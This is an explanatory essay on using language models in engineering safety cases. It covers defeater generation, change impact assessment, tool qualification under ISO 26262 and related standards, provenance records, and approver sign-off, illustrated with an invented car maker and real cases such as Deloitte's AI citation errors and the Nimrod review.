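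Suppose the model makes the same mistake while looking for defeaters, and produces the doubt that the safety case never considers a failure of the infrared sensors. Pettifer looks for the sensors, finds none and deletes the doubt. This takes her a few minutes and leaves the car as safe as before. In Viger's terms, the model has created false doubt instead of false confidence, and false doubt leads to too much caution.

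This is a good argument for starting with defeaters, but only if somebody has time to look at each one properly. A model can produce doubts far faster than an engineer can assess them. If Ardley's model produced 2,000 and Pettifer had 50 hours, she would have a minute and a half for each. After dismissing a hundred silly ones, she might well dismiss the next without reading it carefully, and that one could be about the bracket that partly blocks the radar. The safety case would then record a real danger as a doubt that an engineer had considered and rejected.

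The argument also fails if the team treats the model's list of doubts as complete. If the list has 60 doubts and all are easy to answer, resolving them makes the safety case look better without testing it much. Ardley could guard against this by leaving a known weakness out of what it tells the model and checking whether the weakness appears in the model's list.

Too much caution in the braking system can itself be dangerous. Suppose the model wrongly suggests that the new camera will mistake road signs for pedestrians, and Ardley responds by making the software slower to react. The change addresses a risk of ghost braking that never existed and makes the car more likely to miss a real pedestrian. A false doubt does little harm if an engineer only has to investigate it, but anyone changing the design in response first needs evidence that the doubt is true.

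### Finding what a change affects

Ardley's next job is to find every part of the old safety case that the new camera affects, a task engineers call change impact assessment. Kokaly (2017) cites the safety researcher Nancy Leveson's finding that poor impact assessment was among the causes of past accidents. The work is tedious because a safety case can contain thousands of connected claims and pieces of evidence, and a small change to the system can affect distant parts of the argument.

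Viger, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Supporting Change Impact Assessment with LLMs*, set out the case for using language models here, and Viger's talk describes a process with four steps. At Ardley, it would go like this:

1. Pettifer gives the model the background, including the old safety case and the design of the braking system.
2. She describes the change and what the revised case has to achieve. "We are fitting a new camera" isn't enough. She needs to say that the sensor, the lens and the time taken to deliver an image all differ, that the radar and brakes stay the same, and that the case must still support the same top claim.
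3. The model lists the parts of the case that the change affects, with a reason for each.
4. Pettifer checks the list and revises those parts of the case herself.

The difficult parts to find are those that don't mention the camera, as a few examples from Ardley's case show:

| Part of the safety case | Mentions the camera? | Does the change affect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of pedestrian detection | Yes | Yes, because the test images came from the old camera. |
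| Check that rejects unfamiliar images | Yes | Yes, because it learned from the old camera's images. |
| Calculation of stopping distance | No | Yes, if the new camera delivers its images later. |
| Instructions for replacing a windscreen | No | Yes, if the new lens needs more exact alignment. |
| Strength of the brake discs | No | No. |

At 70 km/h, a car travels 19.4 metres per second, so if the new camera adds a tenth of a second, the car travels almost two metres further before it starts to brake. That could be enough to hit someone. A search for the word "camera" would never lead Pettifer to the stopping distance. A language model might connect the two because it can use the meaning of the text, which Viger sees as one of the main attractions. Nobody has to draw and maintain links between the parts of the case beforehand.

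By May 2025, Viger's group had found models effective in highly constrained updates, such as correcting typographical errors or replacing every instance of one standard argument with another. Accounting for a new camera would be a much less constrained update. The group was still testing a wider range of changes to find out which kinds models can handle.

The evidence is firmer for a related task, finding the requirements that a change affects. *LLM-Driven Cost-Effective Requirements Change Impact Analysis* (2025) tested several language models on this task. The best combination of model and prompt found 93.3% of the affected requirements in a benchmark dataset and 95.8% in a new dataset from industry. Engineers had to read only the requirements the model picked out, which made up 2.1% to 8.5% of the total. Models have improved since 2025, so newer ones may do better, but a safety case is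 probably harder to search than a list of requirements.

These results are impressive, but a few misses can matter a great deal. Suppose the new camera affects 60 parts of Ardley's case. On average, a model that finds 95.8% of them will miss two or three, and one that finds 93.3% will miss four. The stopping distance could be among the missed parts. If the misses are independent, the chance of a complete list is about 8% (0.958^60) for the first model and less than 2% (0.933^60) for the second.

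Pettifer could look for parts the model missed by checking a sample of everything it left off its list. Reading the list itself more carefully wouldn't reveal them. Suppose the case has 2,000 parts and the model lists 100 as affected by the change. If she reads 299 of the other 1,900 at random and finds that the change affects none of them, she can be 95% confident that the model missed no more than 17. To rule out even one miss, she would have to read nearly all 1,900, so the model would have saved her very little work.

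Older software can provide a stronger guarantee. Kokaly and colleagues developed a method that works from a formal model of the system and finds every affected element, though it is conservative and also flags some that turn out to be fine. It can presumably follow only the connections that somebody has put into the model. If Ardley's engineers never recorded that the stopping distance depends on the camera's timing, the guarantee won't cover that dependency.

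The two approaches would work well together. Ardley could use the older method to produce a long list from the recorded connections, then ask a language model for anything else the change might affect. Pettifer would review both lists. She shouldn't let the language model shorten the first list to save time, since a single wrong deletion would undo the guarantee. For a change to the camera, she could also ask the brake and radar engineers what they have assumed about it.

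One commercial trial reports much larger benefits. In Ketryx's *AI-Assisted Change Impact Assessment*, nine engineers improved their completeness by 164% and their accuracy by 118% when they used AI, and they needed 38% less time. Everyone who used AI decided correctly whether the change required the company to revalidate the system. Ketryx sells the software, and the "half the time" in the paper's title overstates the reported 38% reduction.

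Some of the improvement may also have come from having everything in one place. With AI, the engineers had the requirements, risk analyses and tests in one connected system, while by hand they had to switch between separate tools. If completeness means the share of affected items that people found, it can't exceed 100%, so the engineers must have found at most 38% of them by hand. The trial therefore shows a large improvement on a very poor starting point, but doesn't show that a model would help a team that already does this well.

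### What the NASA review found

Graydon and Lehman reviewed this research for NASA and found that nobody had yet demonstrated that the proposed uses work. Their slides, *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (2025), cover 14 works on language models and safety cases or similar arguments. Seven proposed using models to generate arguments or parts of them, six to generate defeaters, and four to translate parts of an argument into a formal language for other analyses. Some proposed more than one use.

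Only eight of the 14 works described any study of whether their idea worked. Some of these studies tested a model's competence by asking it questions about safety-case notations. A model, like an engineer, could answer every question about GSN correctly and still write an argument that relies on the wrong test report. Four of the works were workshop papers and another four were preprints, so the field was still at an early stage.

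Research has progressed somewhat since then. Viger's figures for practitioners, presented in the same month as the NASA slides, show what engineers chose to keep, which is closer to real use than a quiz. The work on changing requirements compared models' answers with known ones, which made it possible to count what the models missed. Researchers have also begun to test models as reviewers of finished safety cases, which *LLMs as Judges* says no earlier work had tried.

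None of these studies compares the number of errors left after review in safety cases written with and without a model. The Idaho laboratory's plan comes closest, but the team will call its trial a success if the document meets the department's acceptance criteria. A document can meet them and still contain a mistake that its reviewers missed.

A company could run a stricter test on a smaller scale. It would take a system with a well-understood history, put known errors into the design documents, and have two teams write the same part of the safety case, one with a model and one without. An assessor who didn't know which team had used the model would look for the errors in both versions. The company would also record everyone's hours, including those spent checking the model's work, which are missing from the Department of Energy's announcement.

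## Justifying the tool and recording its use

Published trials show little about how a model will perform on a particular company's work, so the company has to make its own case for using the tool. Safety standards have long required this for software such as compilers, which turn source code into code that a machine can run. The process is called tool qualification, and in it a project shows that engineers can rely on a software tool for a stated use. The rules are older than language models but still apply to them, with some awkward results.

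### How standards grade a tool

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics and software, sorts development tools into three classes. A T1 tool produces nothing that could directly or indirectly affect the code running in the safety system. A T2 tool helps with testing or verification, so it could miss a defect but couldn't create one. A T3 tool, such as a compiler, contributes to the running code and could put a defect into it. The company must assess how T2 and T3 tools could fail and how much it relies on them. For T3 tools, it also needs evidence that they work as documented.

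These classes fit language models poorly. The standard's examples of T1 include text editors and tools that support the writing of requirements, provided they don't generate code. A company could put a model that drafts hazard tables in T1, the class with the fewest demands. But if a hazard is missing from the table, nobody writes software to control it, so the omission affects the code indirectly. The old examples presumably rest on the assumption that a person supplies the content. T3 seems to fit such a model better under the standard's definitions.

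In aviation, a project has to qualify a tool only if the tool eliminates, shortens or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output. DO-330 has five tool qualification levels, from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5. Tan notes that the level depends on the tool's potential impact on the software life cycle and on how critical the software is. A tool that writes code for the most critical software needs TQL-1, while one whose only possible failure is missing an error needs TQL-5.

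ISO 26262, the vehicle standard, has separate steps for evaluating a tool and qualifying it, as the chip maker Renesas explains. In the evaluation, the company rates the tool on two scales:

- **Tool impact.** TI1 means that a malfunction could neither introduce an error into the safety-related system nor fail to detect one. Every other tool is TI2.
- **Tool error detection.** TD1 means high confidence that somebody or something will prevent or detect the malfunction. TD2 means medium confidence, and TD3 covers everything else.

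The two ratings together give the tool confidence level, or TCL. A tool rated TI1 or TD1 is at TCL1 and needs no qualification. A TI2 tool is at TCL2 if it is rated TD2 and at TCL3 if it is rated TD3. A company unsure of a rating should choose the more cautious one.

### Classifying Ardley's hazard tool

Suppose Ardley lets a model draft the hazard table for the new camera, and Joan Pettifer then reviews it. The tool's impact is clearly TI2, since a wrong entry could lead Ardley to control a hazard badly or not at all. The detection rating depends on the error:

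| Possible error in the draft | How Ardley would notice | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| It cites a test report that doesn't exist. | Software compares every reference with Ardley's list of documents. | TD1 |
| It rates ghost braking as easy for the driver to control. | Pettifer and a colleague rate every hazard again without seeing the draft's ratings. | TD2, perhaps TD1 |
| It omits the garage that replaces a windscreen and leaves the camera out of line. | Pettifer might happen to think of it. | TD3 |

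The omission is the hardest error to detect, so it sets the level at TCL3. Ardley could argue for a lower level without changing the model. If Pettifer and a colleague each list the hazards before they see the model's list, Ardley has a systematic way of noticing omissions and could argue for TD2, and so TCL2. It could even argue for TCL1 if the model only suggests additions to a finished list and the safety case takes no credit for the model's search, because an omission by the model would then leave the engineers' analysis no less complete.

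If Ardley rated the model TD1, it would be claiming that its reviewers will catch the model's errors, so it would have no obligation to qualify the model. It would then rely entirely on the reviewers. This gives companies a reason to overrate their reviewers, and ISO 26262 does not define "high" confidence as a percentage. The reviewer in Siddique's example, who found about 9% of the issues the AI had missed, would not justify a TD1 rating on any reasonable reading.

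Ardley could support its rating by planting errors in a draft for an older car and counting how many the reviewers catch. If the errors are independent, the reviewers must catch 29 out of 29 to show with 95% confidence that they catch at least 90%. This is the same calculation used earlier for a statistical gate. Some of the planted errors should be missing hazards, because those are harder to notice than wrong entries. The reviewers shouldn't know which draft is the test.

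If a company has a second model check the first, their agreement on a hazard list can't by itself justify TD1, because both may have missed the same hazard. Tan cites research that found substantially correlated errors across more than 350 language models. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different suppliers.

If the tool stays at TCL3, Ardley has to qualify it. ISO 26262 offers four methods, and the preferred ones depend on how serious the hazards are. For the two most serious classes, which could include ghost braking, the preferred methods are validating the tool or using one developed to a safety standard. A general-purpose language model is unlikely to have been developed that way. The other two methods are relying on a record of successful use, which is hard to build when new versions arrive every few months, and evaluating how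 the supplier developed the tool, which needs access the supplier may not give. That leaves most companies with validation, which means testing the tool against stated requirements.

### What the newer documents add

The main published document on AI and functional safety is ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (January 2024). It is a technical report, so it sets no requirements. The Bureau of Indian Standards publishes the same text as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). Most of it concerns AI inside a safety function, but its example of a classification scheme has two levels for AI used only during development. Level B1 applies if the function being developed can make decisions automatically, and B2 if it can't. Ardley's drafting model would probably be at B1, because the braking system decides by itself when to brake.

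The scheme also sorts the AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology under existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, such as further verification. For Class III, no adequate methods were known when the report came out. A deep learning model is probably in Class II or III, so Ardley would have to argue for Class II by showing that it can check the output well enough. If it can't, the scheme gives it no way to justify using the model. That is defensible for software that controls brakes, but it seems too strict for a model whose suggestions an engineer compares with a finished list, and the report gives little help in distinguishing the two.

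Its planned successor should be more specific. Part 1 of ISO/IEC TS 22440 will set requirements that cover AI used to design, develop and verify safety-related functions, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a page on the project by the German standards body DIN. Annex C deals with classifying and qualifying AI tools. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), a set of slides from a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, still listed ISO/IEC 22440 as a draft in June 2026. Part 3, which contains examples, was at the committee stage in the spring, and comments on it closed on 11 April, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*. A company can prepare for Annex C, but it shouldn't claim to comply with a draft that may still change.

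A new aviation standard, ED-324 (also called ARP6983), is planned for publication at the end of 2026, according to ELISA's slides. It covers the development of machine-learning components for aircraft, so it won't settle how to qualify a model that writes about them.

### Qualifying the workflow

Siddique thinks qualifying the tool is the wrong aim. Under existing standards and the planned Annex C, as Siddique describes them, an AI output is either correct or incorrect, and the question is then whether people can catch the errors. But a hazard list can be plausible and accurate in every entry yet incomplete. Siddique points out that such a list isn't "malfunctioning" under current definitions, although it makes the reviewer less likely to notice what is missing.

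Ardley's classification shows why the definition of a malfunction matters. Under ISO 26262, a company rates how well it detects malfunctions. If Ardley decided that an omitted hazard, the most dangerous error, was not a malfunction, it could delete the last row of the table, rate everything else TD1 and conclude that the tool needs no qualification.

Siddique would qualify the workflow instead. The qualification would cover the model, its instructions, the order in which people and the model work, and the reviewers' competence and available time. Siddique regards cutting that time as a safety-critical decision, and it would then invalidate the old result just as a new model would. In practice, qualifying the workflow would resemble the trial that Ardley could run on an older car.

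Siddique is a little unfair to ISO 26262, because the detection rating already depends on what people do after the tool has finished. A company can also reduce the problem by writing a requirement for completeness. Nobody can verify that a tool lists every hazard, but Ardley could require the model to find at least 90% of the known hazards of three earlier cars. If it finds fewer, it has failed its specification and has clearly malfunctioned.

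There are also good reasons to keep tool qualification. No standard yet sets out a procedure for qualifying a workflow, and nobody has measured the effects in Siddique's formulas among safety engineers. A workflow trial takes many hours of engineers' time and usually produces a small sample. Some faults are much easier to find by testing the tool alone. Suppose Ardley's drafting software passes only the first 200 pages of a specification to the model without warning. Reviewers might not notice for months, but a test with a made-up requirement on page 201 would reveal the fault in a minute.

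Ardley should therefore test the tool for reproducible faults, such as lost pages, damaged tables and references to the wrong issue of a document. It should test the workflow for omissions, because people also affect whether an omission is caught. Siddique's proposals for standards would extend tool qualification to cover how people and AI work together, which is compatible with testing both the tool and the workflow.

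### Two precedents for disclosure

The company also needs a record of what happened in each safety case, because neither kind of qualification provides one. The law already requires a very simple record at some hazardous sites. Under the European Union's Seveso III directive, operators of sites with large quantities of dangerous substances must send the authorities a safety report that names the relevant organisations involved in drawing it up. In Britain, *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* contain a similar requirement.

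The rule is easy to follow, and it lets an inspector see whether the operator wrote the report or bought it. But a list of names doesn't show who wrote which part. A language model also isn't an organisation, and its supplier normally doesn't know the report exists. So an operator could name every consultant, leave out the model that drafted half the text, and still appear to comply.

A dispute in Australia shows what can go wrong when readers don't know that a report's writers used AI. In December 2024 the government's employment department hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the IT system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. The department wanted independent evidence that the system worked as intended, so this assurance review had a similar purpose to a safety case. According to *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025), the 237-page report cited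 academic works that don't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher, noticed the problem when he saw that the report credited a colleague with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field.

In a letter released by the Department of Finance (2025), Deloitte explained that it had used a ChatGPT-based tool, with the employment department's agreement, to analyse the system's code. Shortly before delivering the report, Deloitte's staff also used ChatGPT and an in-house assistant, MyAssist, to shorten the summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. Deloitte's investigation found that these tools had introduced errors into the citations.

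Unlike the original, the corrected version disclosed the use of AI. According to Malay Mail (2025), its appendix described a tool chain based on GPT-4o and licensed by the department. That was the agreed tool for analysing code. Deloitte's letter about the corrections, released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025), also mentions recording only the agreed use. A reader with only that disclosure would not have learned about the AI that damaged the footnotes.

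The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations complained that Deloitte had never told it that AI caused the errors, and noted that Deloitte had acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI. The department asked Deloitte to return the final instalment of A$97,587.11. CFO Dive reports that Deloitte refunded more than A$97,000 of a contract originally worth about A$440,000, or roughly 22%. Deloitte maintained that the errors didn't affect its findings. The department published another corrected version in February 2026, according to its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

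The errors came from a task that most people would consider too minor to disclose. ONR's draft principles would require disclosure only where AI substantially influences content or analysis, and formatting citations seems to fall below that threshold. But Deloitte's staff had also asked the AI to complete the citations, which invited it to supply details that weren't in the draft. In a safety case, an invented test report could leave a claim about the brakes with no evidence.

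Deloitte's accounts of the checking are also hard to reconcile. In its September letter, Deloitte said that staff had been trained to check AI output against its sources, and that their review caught some errors and missed others. In an October apology, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". A note of who had opened each source, and when, would have shown how much checking staff did. Newer language models may invent fewer references than the two involved, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, but such a note is needed whatever the error rate.

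### What to record

A provenance record shows which parts of a safety case a model produced or influenced, from what inputs, and who checked them. No standard seems to prescribe its contents. Tan's framework has a record for each workflow unit, but this mainly sets out how the company will accept the output, with the requirement, the check, the fallback and the evidence needed. A provenance record adds what people then did. It should cover at least the following:

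- **Model and version.** The name of a product isn't enough. Deloitte's MyAssist ran on two different models, so the name "MyAssist" wouldn't reveal which one had completed a citation. The record should also include settings that affect the answer, such as whether the model could search the web.
- **Instructions.** These show what the model had to do and what it was free to invent. A request to format a list and a request to complete it can produce documents that look the same.
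- **Source documents.** The record needs the issue number of each one, and any obvious document that the model didn't receive. A hazard list from the wrong issue of the camera specification may be perfectly consistent with that issue.
- **Parts affected.** This includes decisions that left no text, such as Pettifer's decision not to repeat the radar tests.
- **Rejected output.** A dismissed hazard needs a reason, because the dismissal may turn out to be wrong. Rejected wording doesn't.
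- **Checks.** "Reviewed" reveals very little. "Compared each stopping distance with test report 114" can be repeated by someone else.
- **Acceptance.** The record names the person who accepted each part and gives the reason.

It should also state whether the engineers or the model worked first. Siddique points out that two failure tables can look identical even though engineers thought one through and merely accepted the other from a model.

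The company should keep the model's output as well as the instructions, because the same instructions may produce a different answer next time.

### A record for the new camera

Here is how Ardley might fill in a record for the hazards of the new camera. The tool, the model and all the details are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Part of the case | Section 4.2, hazards created by the new camera. It lists 31 hazards. |
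| Tool and model | Ardley drafting tool 2.3 with the model Calder 4, version of 2 November 2026. Web search was off. |
| Order of work | J. Pettifer and S. Okoro each listed hazards alone. D. Lin ran the model separately on 10 November and saved its list unread. Pettifer combined the lists on 12 November, and the model searched again using the combined list. |
| Instructions | File HZ-07. The model had to list ways the camera could cause late, missing or unnecessary braking, and cite a page for each. |
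| Sources supplied | Camera specification, issue D; braking design, issue 14; old hazard analysis, issue 9. The model did not have the garage repair manual. |
| Model's contribution | The engineers found 25 hazards. The model's first list contained 14 of these and 5 valid new ones. Its second search added 1. |
| Rejected output | 11 suggestions. Four assumed an infrared sensor that the car doesn't have, and seven repeated listed hazards in other words. |
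| Checks | Pettifer opened every cited page and corrected one reference. Okoro compared the list with warranty claims about the old camera. |
| Accepted by | J. Pettifer, 16 November 2026. She accepted the six new hazards because each has a cause that she could trace in the braking design. |
| Still open | Nobody has tested how far a replacement windscreen can move the camera. Okoro will do this before the case goes for signature. |

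The one-page record contains information that the hazard table doesn't. The engineers and the model made their first lists independently, so a reader can estimate how many hazards both missed, the same way as from Viger's defeater figures earlier. The engineers alone found 11 hazards, the model alone found 5 and both found 14, so the estimate is 11 × 5 / 14, or about four. As with the defeaters, the true number may well be higher. The record also shows that the model never had the repair manual, so its list is weak evidence about anything that happens in a garage.

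### When the supplier changes the model

If the supplier replaces Calder 4 in January, the hazard section remains valid, because Pettifer accepted the hazards after checking them against the design, and neither has changed. But Ardley's tests of the tool apply to the old version, so it has to repeat them before using the new one at TCL2 or TCL3. It also has to recalibrate any statistical gate.

The detection rating also needs reassessing, even if the review process is the same. A newer model may make fewer mistakes but write more convincingly, and reviewers who reliably caught the old model's crude errors may miss subtler ones. Ardley could keep a set of old designs with known hazards, run each new version on them, and compare which hazards it misses as well as its overall score. A new version that finds 92% of the hazards instead of 88% could still miss one that the old version always found.

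All this assumes that Ardley knows about the change. Some suppliers update the model behind a product without changing the product's name. A company should ask for a fixed version and for notice before the supplier withdraws it. Similarly, the example scheme in TR 5469 allows development tools to learn only offline, not while in use. The version should also not change halfway through a task, or Ardley will need to record which version produced which rows.

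The engineering company AtkinsRéalis has built a tool that uses language models to find evidence for safety claims. Its staff described the tool to Powell in an interview for BCS, the British professional body for computing. A small group of experienced users tries each new version before everyone gets it, and the company also tests the tool on completed safety cases. The tool keeps an audit trail of how it reached a conclusion and reports when it can't find evidence. These are sensible precautions, although the interview doesn't include error rates or the names of the models.

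Provenance records are most valuable when someone discovers a fault later. Suppose the supplier announces in March that the November version of Calder 4 sometimes dropped rows from long tables. Good records let Ardley check only the sections that relied on that version and a long table, instead of rereading the whole case or leaving possible errors unchecked. Car makers record which vehicles contain parts from which batch for the same reason.

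### How much detail to keep

A one-line note that engineers used AI is too short a record. It wouldn't help Ardley find the dropped rows, and readers might distrust the whole document or none of it.

Saving everything has a different problem, which is that the log becomes too long to read. If engineers have 40 sessions with a model, each with 30 exchanges of 300 words, the log runs to 360,000 words. At 250 words a minute, reading it would take 24 hours. Nobody will do that for one camera, but the log could still give people the impression that somebody has checked the work.

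Ardley can avoid both problems by keeping the information at three levels of detail. The safety case has only a short statement for each main argument, which points to a one-page record like the one above. The full log stays in an archive, which people open only during an investigation. Ardley should keep that archive itself, because a supplier may delete old sessions.

The amount of detail should also depend on how much harm an error could do. The hazard analysis should have a full record. Spelling corrections need only one entry for the whole document, with a before-and-after comparison so that an engineer can spot any change of meaning. Completing references is one of the more serious uses, as Deloitte's experience shows.

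Engineers will fill in the records badly if nobody uses them. The reason for acceptance is the field most likely to become a stock phrase repeated on every page, such as "reviewed and found acceptable". Ardley could test its records once a year by giving them to an engineer from another project and asking a question like "Which sections relied on issue C of the camera specification?" If the engineer can't answer within an hour, the records need different fields or better entries. Ardley can drop a field if nobody can think of a question it would help to answer.

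## Reviewing and signing the case

A provenance record shows who accepted each part of a safety case, but someone still has to decide whether the company can rely on the whole case. At Ardley Motors, the approver, Owen Tarrant, makes that decision. If he signs a case he doesn't understand, the people who build and repair the car will act on a judgement that nobody made. The best-documented example of someone signing without making that judgement did not involve AI.

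### The Nimrod signatures

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the loss and concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had most likely overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and ignited on a hot duct. The danger had existed for years, and he thought a careful safety case would have revealed it and prevented the accident.

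*Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces Haddon-Cave's executive summary, which describes each organisation's role in the Nimrod safety case between 2001 and 2005. BAE Systems drafted the first two phases. The Ministry of Defence team in charge of the aircraft signed off BAE's work and completed the third phase itself. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

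BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The fire hazard had both labels, so the two groups overlap and together make up less than 70% of the hazards. At the handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the job, and deliberately didn't disclose how many hazards remained open. The ministry's team had put a relatively junior person in charge of the project and didn't read BAE's reports carefully. QinetiQ signed without reading any of the reports. The ministry's team later classed the fire hazard as "Tolerable".

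In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), Haddon-Cave recalled that the Nimrod safety case was signed off during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. Nobody at the Nimrods' home base had helped to draw up the case, and very few people there knew it existed. According to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, the wing commander who signed it hadn't checked it carefully. BAE Systems' *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009) accepted full responsibility for failings in how the company had applied its own procedures, and apologised.

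Either signatory could probably have found the problem by checking the list of hazards and counting the open ones. They had little reason to look, because most people involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of successful flying was safe. Having an independent adviser may also have reassured the ministry's team. The second signature, from QinetiQ, added nothing because QinetiQ hadn't read the reports either.

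Empty sign-off can therefore happen without AI, though AI could make it more common. The Nimrod safety case took four years and cost several hundred thousand pounds. With AI, a company can now produce a document that is as long and looks as finished in days.

### What a signature should certify

Tarrant can't certify that every sentence in the case is true, because he would have to redo the work to find out. He can reasonably certify the following, for a named version of the case and a named model of car:

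- He understands the main arguments, the assumptions behind them and the limits they place on how people use the car.
- The claims that matter most have evidence, and he has looked at that evidence himself.
- He knows which hazards and doubts are still open, and has written down why Ardley can accept each one.
- The people who build and repair the car can meet the conditions in the case.

A general statement of responsibility is not enough for a safety case, because a reader also needs to know what the person who took responsibility checked. ACEC Research Institute's *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026), a report for American engineering firms, has an honest and clear statement of this kind, which is enough for a report on business risks. It discloses that AI tools supported the analysis and drafting, and adds that the content reflects the author's independent judgement and responsibility.

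### What the approver does before signing

Before Tarrant opens the draft, he reads a short description of the change, talks to a mechanic who replaces windscreens, and writes down what the finished case has to cover. He might expect test results in low sun, a new stopping distance and revised repair instructions. He then compares his list with the draft. Reading the draft first could narrow his search for what is missing, much as Siddique expects a model's hazard list to narrow an engineer's search.

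He then asks for a list of everything unfinished, including open hazards, assumptions without evidence and tests nobody has done yet. The Nimrod signatories needed to ask for such a list.

Next, he traces claims to their evidence. He should choose the claims himself, because Joan Pettifer, the author, would tend to choose the ones she is surest of. He follows each claim's references to the original test record, until he can see the result and the conditions of the test. He should also take some test reports from Ardley's archive, including failures, and look for them in the case. If the new camera missed two pedestrians in a fog test and the case never mentions it, the case would be misleading even if every reference in the draft were correct.

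Then he questions Pettifer. She can bring the case and the evidence but not the model, which could supply good answers she hadn't seen before. He might ask which assumption she trusts least, what she changed in the model's draft, or what could make the old radar tests invalid for the new car. Some good engineers explain themselves badly under pressure, so she should be free to draw a diagram or come back the next day. But if she still can't explain an argument, Tarrant shouldn't sign, even if the argument is correct, because Ardley would own a safety case that its author doesn't understand.

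Finally, Tarrant has to be willing to refuse. Ardley's record for the new camera left one test open, on how far a replacement windscreen can move the camera. Suppose the draft now claims that replacement windscreens keep the camera in line, but cites only a plan for the test. Better wording can't fix this. ONR's symptoms of a poor case include a similar fault, where the dutyholder defers an easily resolved shortfall to an action plan with no firm date. Tarrant should wait for the test or approve something narrower. For example, Ardley could restrict windscreen replacement to its own garages, if it had evidence that they align the camera correctly.

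Tarrant can realistically refuse to sign only if he has the authority to delay the launch. If the company has already announced the date and nobody will support him, his signature adds very little.

### A time budget for 200 pages

Suppose Ardley's revised case has 200 pages and 400 references to evidence. The table gives Tarrant's time, calculated from invented rates that a company should replace with its own.

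| Task | Invented rate | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| List what the case must cover | Fixed | 3.0 |
| Read the draft | 4 minutes for each of 200 pages | 13.3 |
| Trace the 12 most important claims | 45 minutes each | 9.0 |
| Check 40 other references at random | 10 minutes each | 6.7 |
| Look for 10 archived test reports in the case | 15 minutes each | 2.5 |
| Question the author | Fixed | 3.0 |
| Check the corrections and decide | Fixed | 3.0 |
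| **Total** | | **40.5** |

A proper review takes Tarrant about a week. Even then, the random check can't show that all the references are right. A sample of 40 would include at least one bad reference about 88% of the time if 20 of the 400 were wrong, but only about a third of the time if four were. The sample mainly tests whether Pettifer's own checking was thorough. If Tarrant finds a bad reference, he should send the whole set back to her instead of correcting only that one.

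The time saved by drafting with the model depends on how long Pettifer spends checking. Suppose she would need 200 hours to write the 200-page case herself. With the model, she spends 16 hours preparing sources, instructions and records, 20 minutes checking each page and 30 hours rewriting weak passages. That comes to about 113 hours, a saving of 87.

Extra review uses up some of that saving. If Pettifer had written the case herself, Tarrant might have needed only 24 hours to review it, because she would have had to think through each argument to write it. With the model's draft, he needs another 16.5 hours and she needs three more for the questioning. The net saving is about 68 hours, or 30% of the original 224. This is worth having, but it falls to about one hour if Pettifer needs 40 minutes to check each page instead of 20.

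A manager who knew only that the model wrote 200 pages in a day might expect to save nearly all of the 200 hours, and might give Tarrant a four-hour afternoon for the review, which allows 72 seconds a page.

### Signs of an empty signature

Ardley can look for some of these signs in its records:

- **The review was too short.** At 400 words a page and 250 words a minute, just reading 200 pages takes five hours and 20 minutes. Anyone who approved the case in less time didn't read all of it, or skimmed.
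- **The approver changed nothing.** A good draft may need few changes, but 200 pages with no corrections, questions or new conditions would be unusual.
- **All the comments are about wording.** The approver read the text but may not have tested the argument.
- **Nobody opened the evidence.** Many document systems log who opened a file and when.
- **The author can't explain an argument.** This is the most serious sign, because it means the first check failed as well as the last.
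- **The approver has never refused a case.** Authors may have prepared every one well, or they may have learned that he always signs.

None of these proves that an approver signed without properly reviewing the case. People can also fake them easily once they know they are being tracked, for instance by leaving a file open over lunch or asking for a few trivial changes. Ardley should treat them as reasons to talk to the approver and should not make them targets.

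### Responsible charge

American engineering law already restricts what an engineer may sign. States license professional engineers, who may put their seal only on work done under their "responsible charge". Many states exempt people who work on their own employer's products, so these rules might not bind someone like Pettifer, but they are the most developed professional rules on the subject.

According to the summary of North Carolina's rule in NCDOT's *Ethics Program* (2026), responsible charge includes the authority to change or reject the work while it is in progress as well as at the end. The engineer must also be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions. Tarrant tests this when he questions Pettifer without the model.

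The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors, which licenses engineers in the state, applied this rule to AI in July 2025. Its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025) require an engineer who uses AI to control all the data that goes into it and to be able to reproduce the output without any AI program. This makes sense for a calculation but is harder to apply to a hazard that the engineer would never have thought of alone. A sensible reading is that the engineer must be able to reach the same conclusion from the evidence, since a literal reading would rule out using AI to find anything new.

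The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) considered a more detailed example in its ethics Case 24-02, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. Engineer A had relied on a mentor to review drafts, but the mentor had retired. Engineer A used AI to draft a report on a pollutant in groundwater and to produce design documents for changes to the groundwater infrastructure. Engineer A checked the report thoroughly against journal articles but gave the designs only a cursory review. The client found that the designs had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features that local regulations required.

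The NSPE's ethics board thought using AI was acceptable in principle for both the report and the designs. It found Engineer A's handling of the report partly unethical, because Engineer A had uploaded the client's private information without permission and left out technical citations. It judged the handling of the designs more harshly, because Engineer A had sealed them without maintaining responsible charge.

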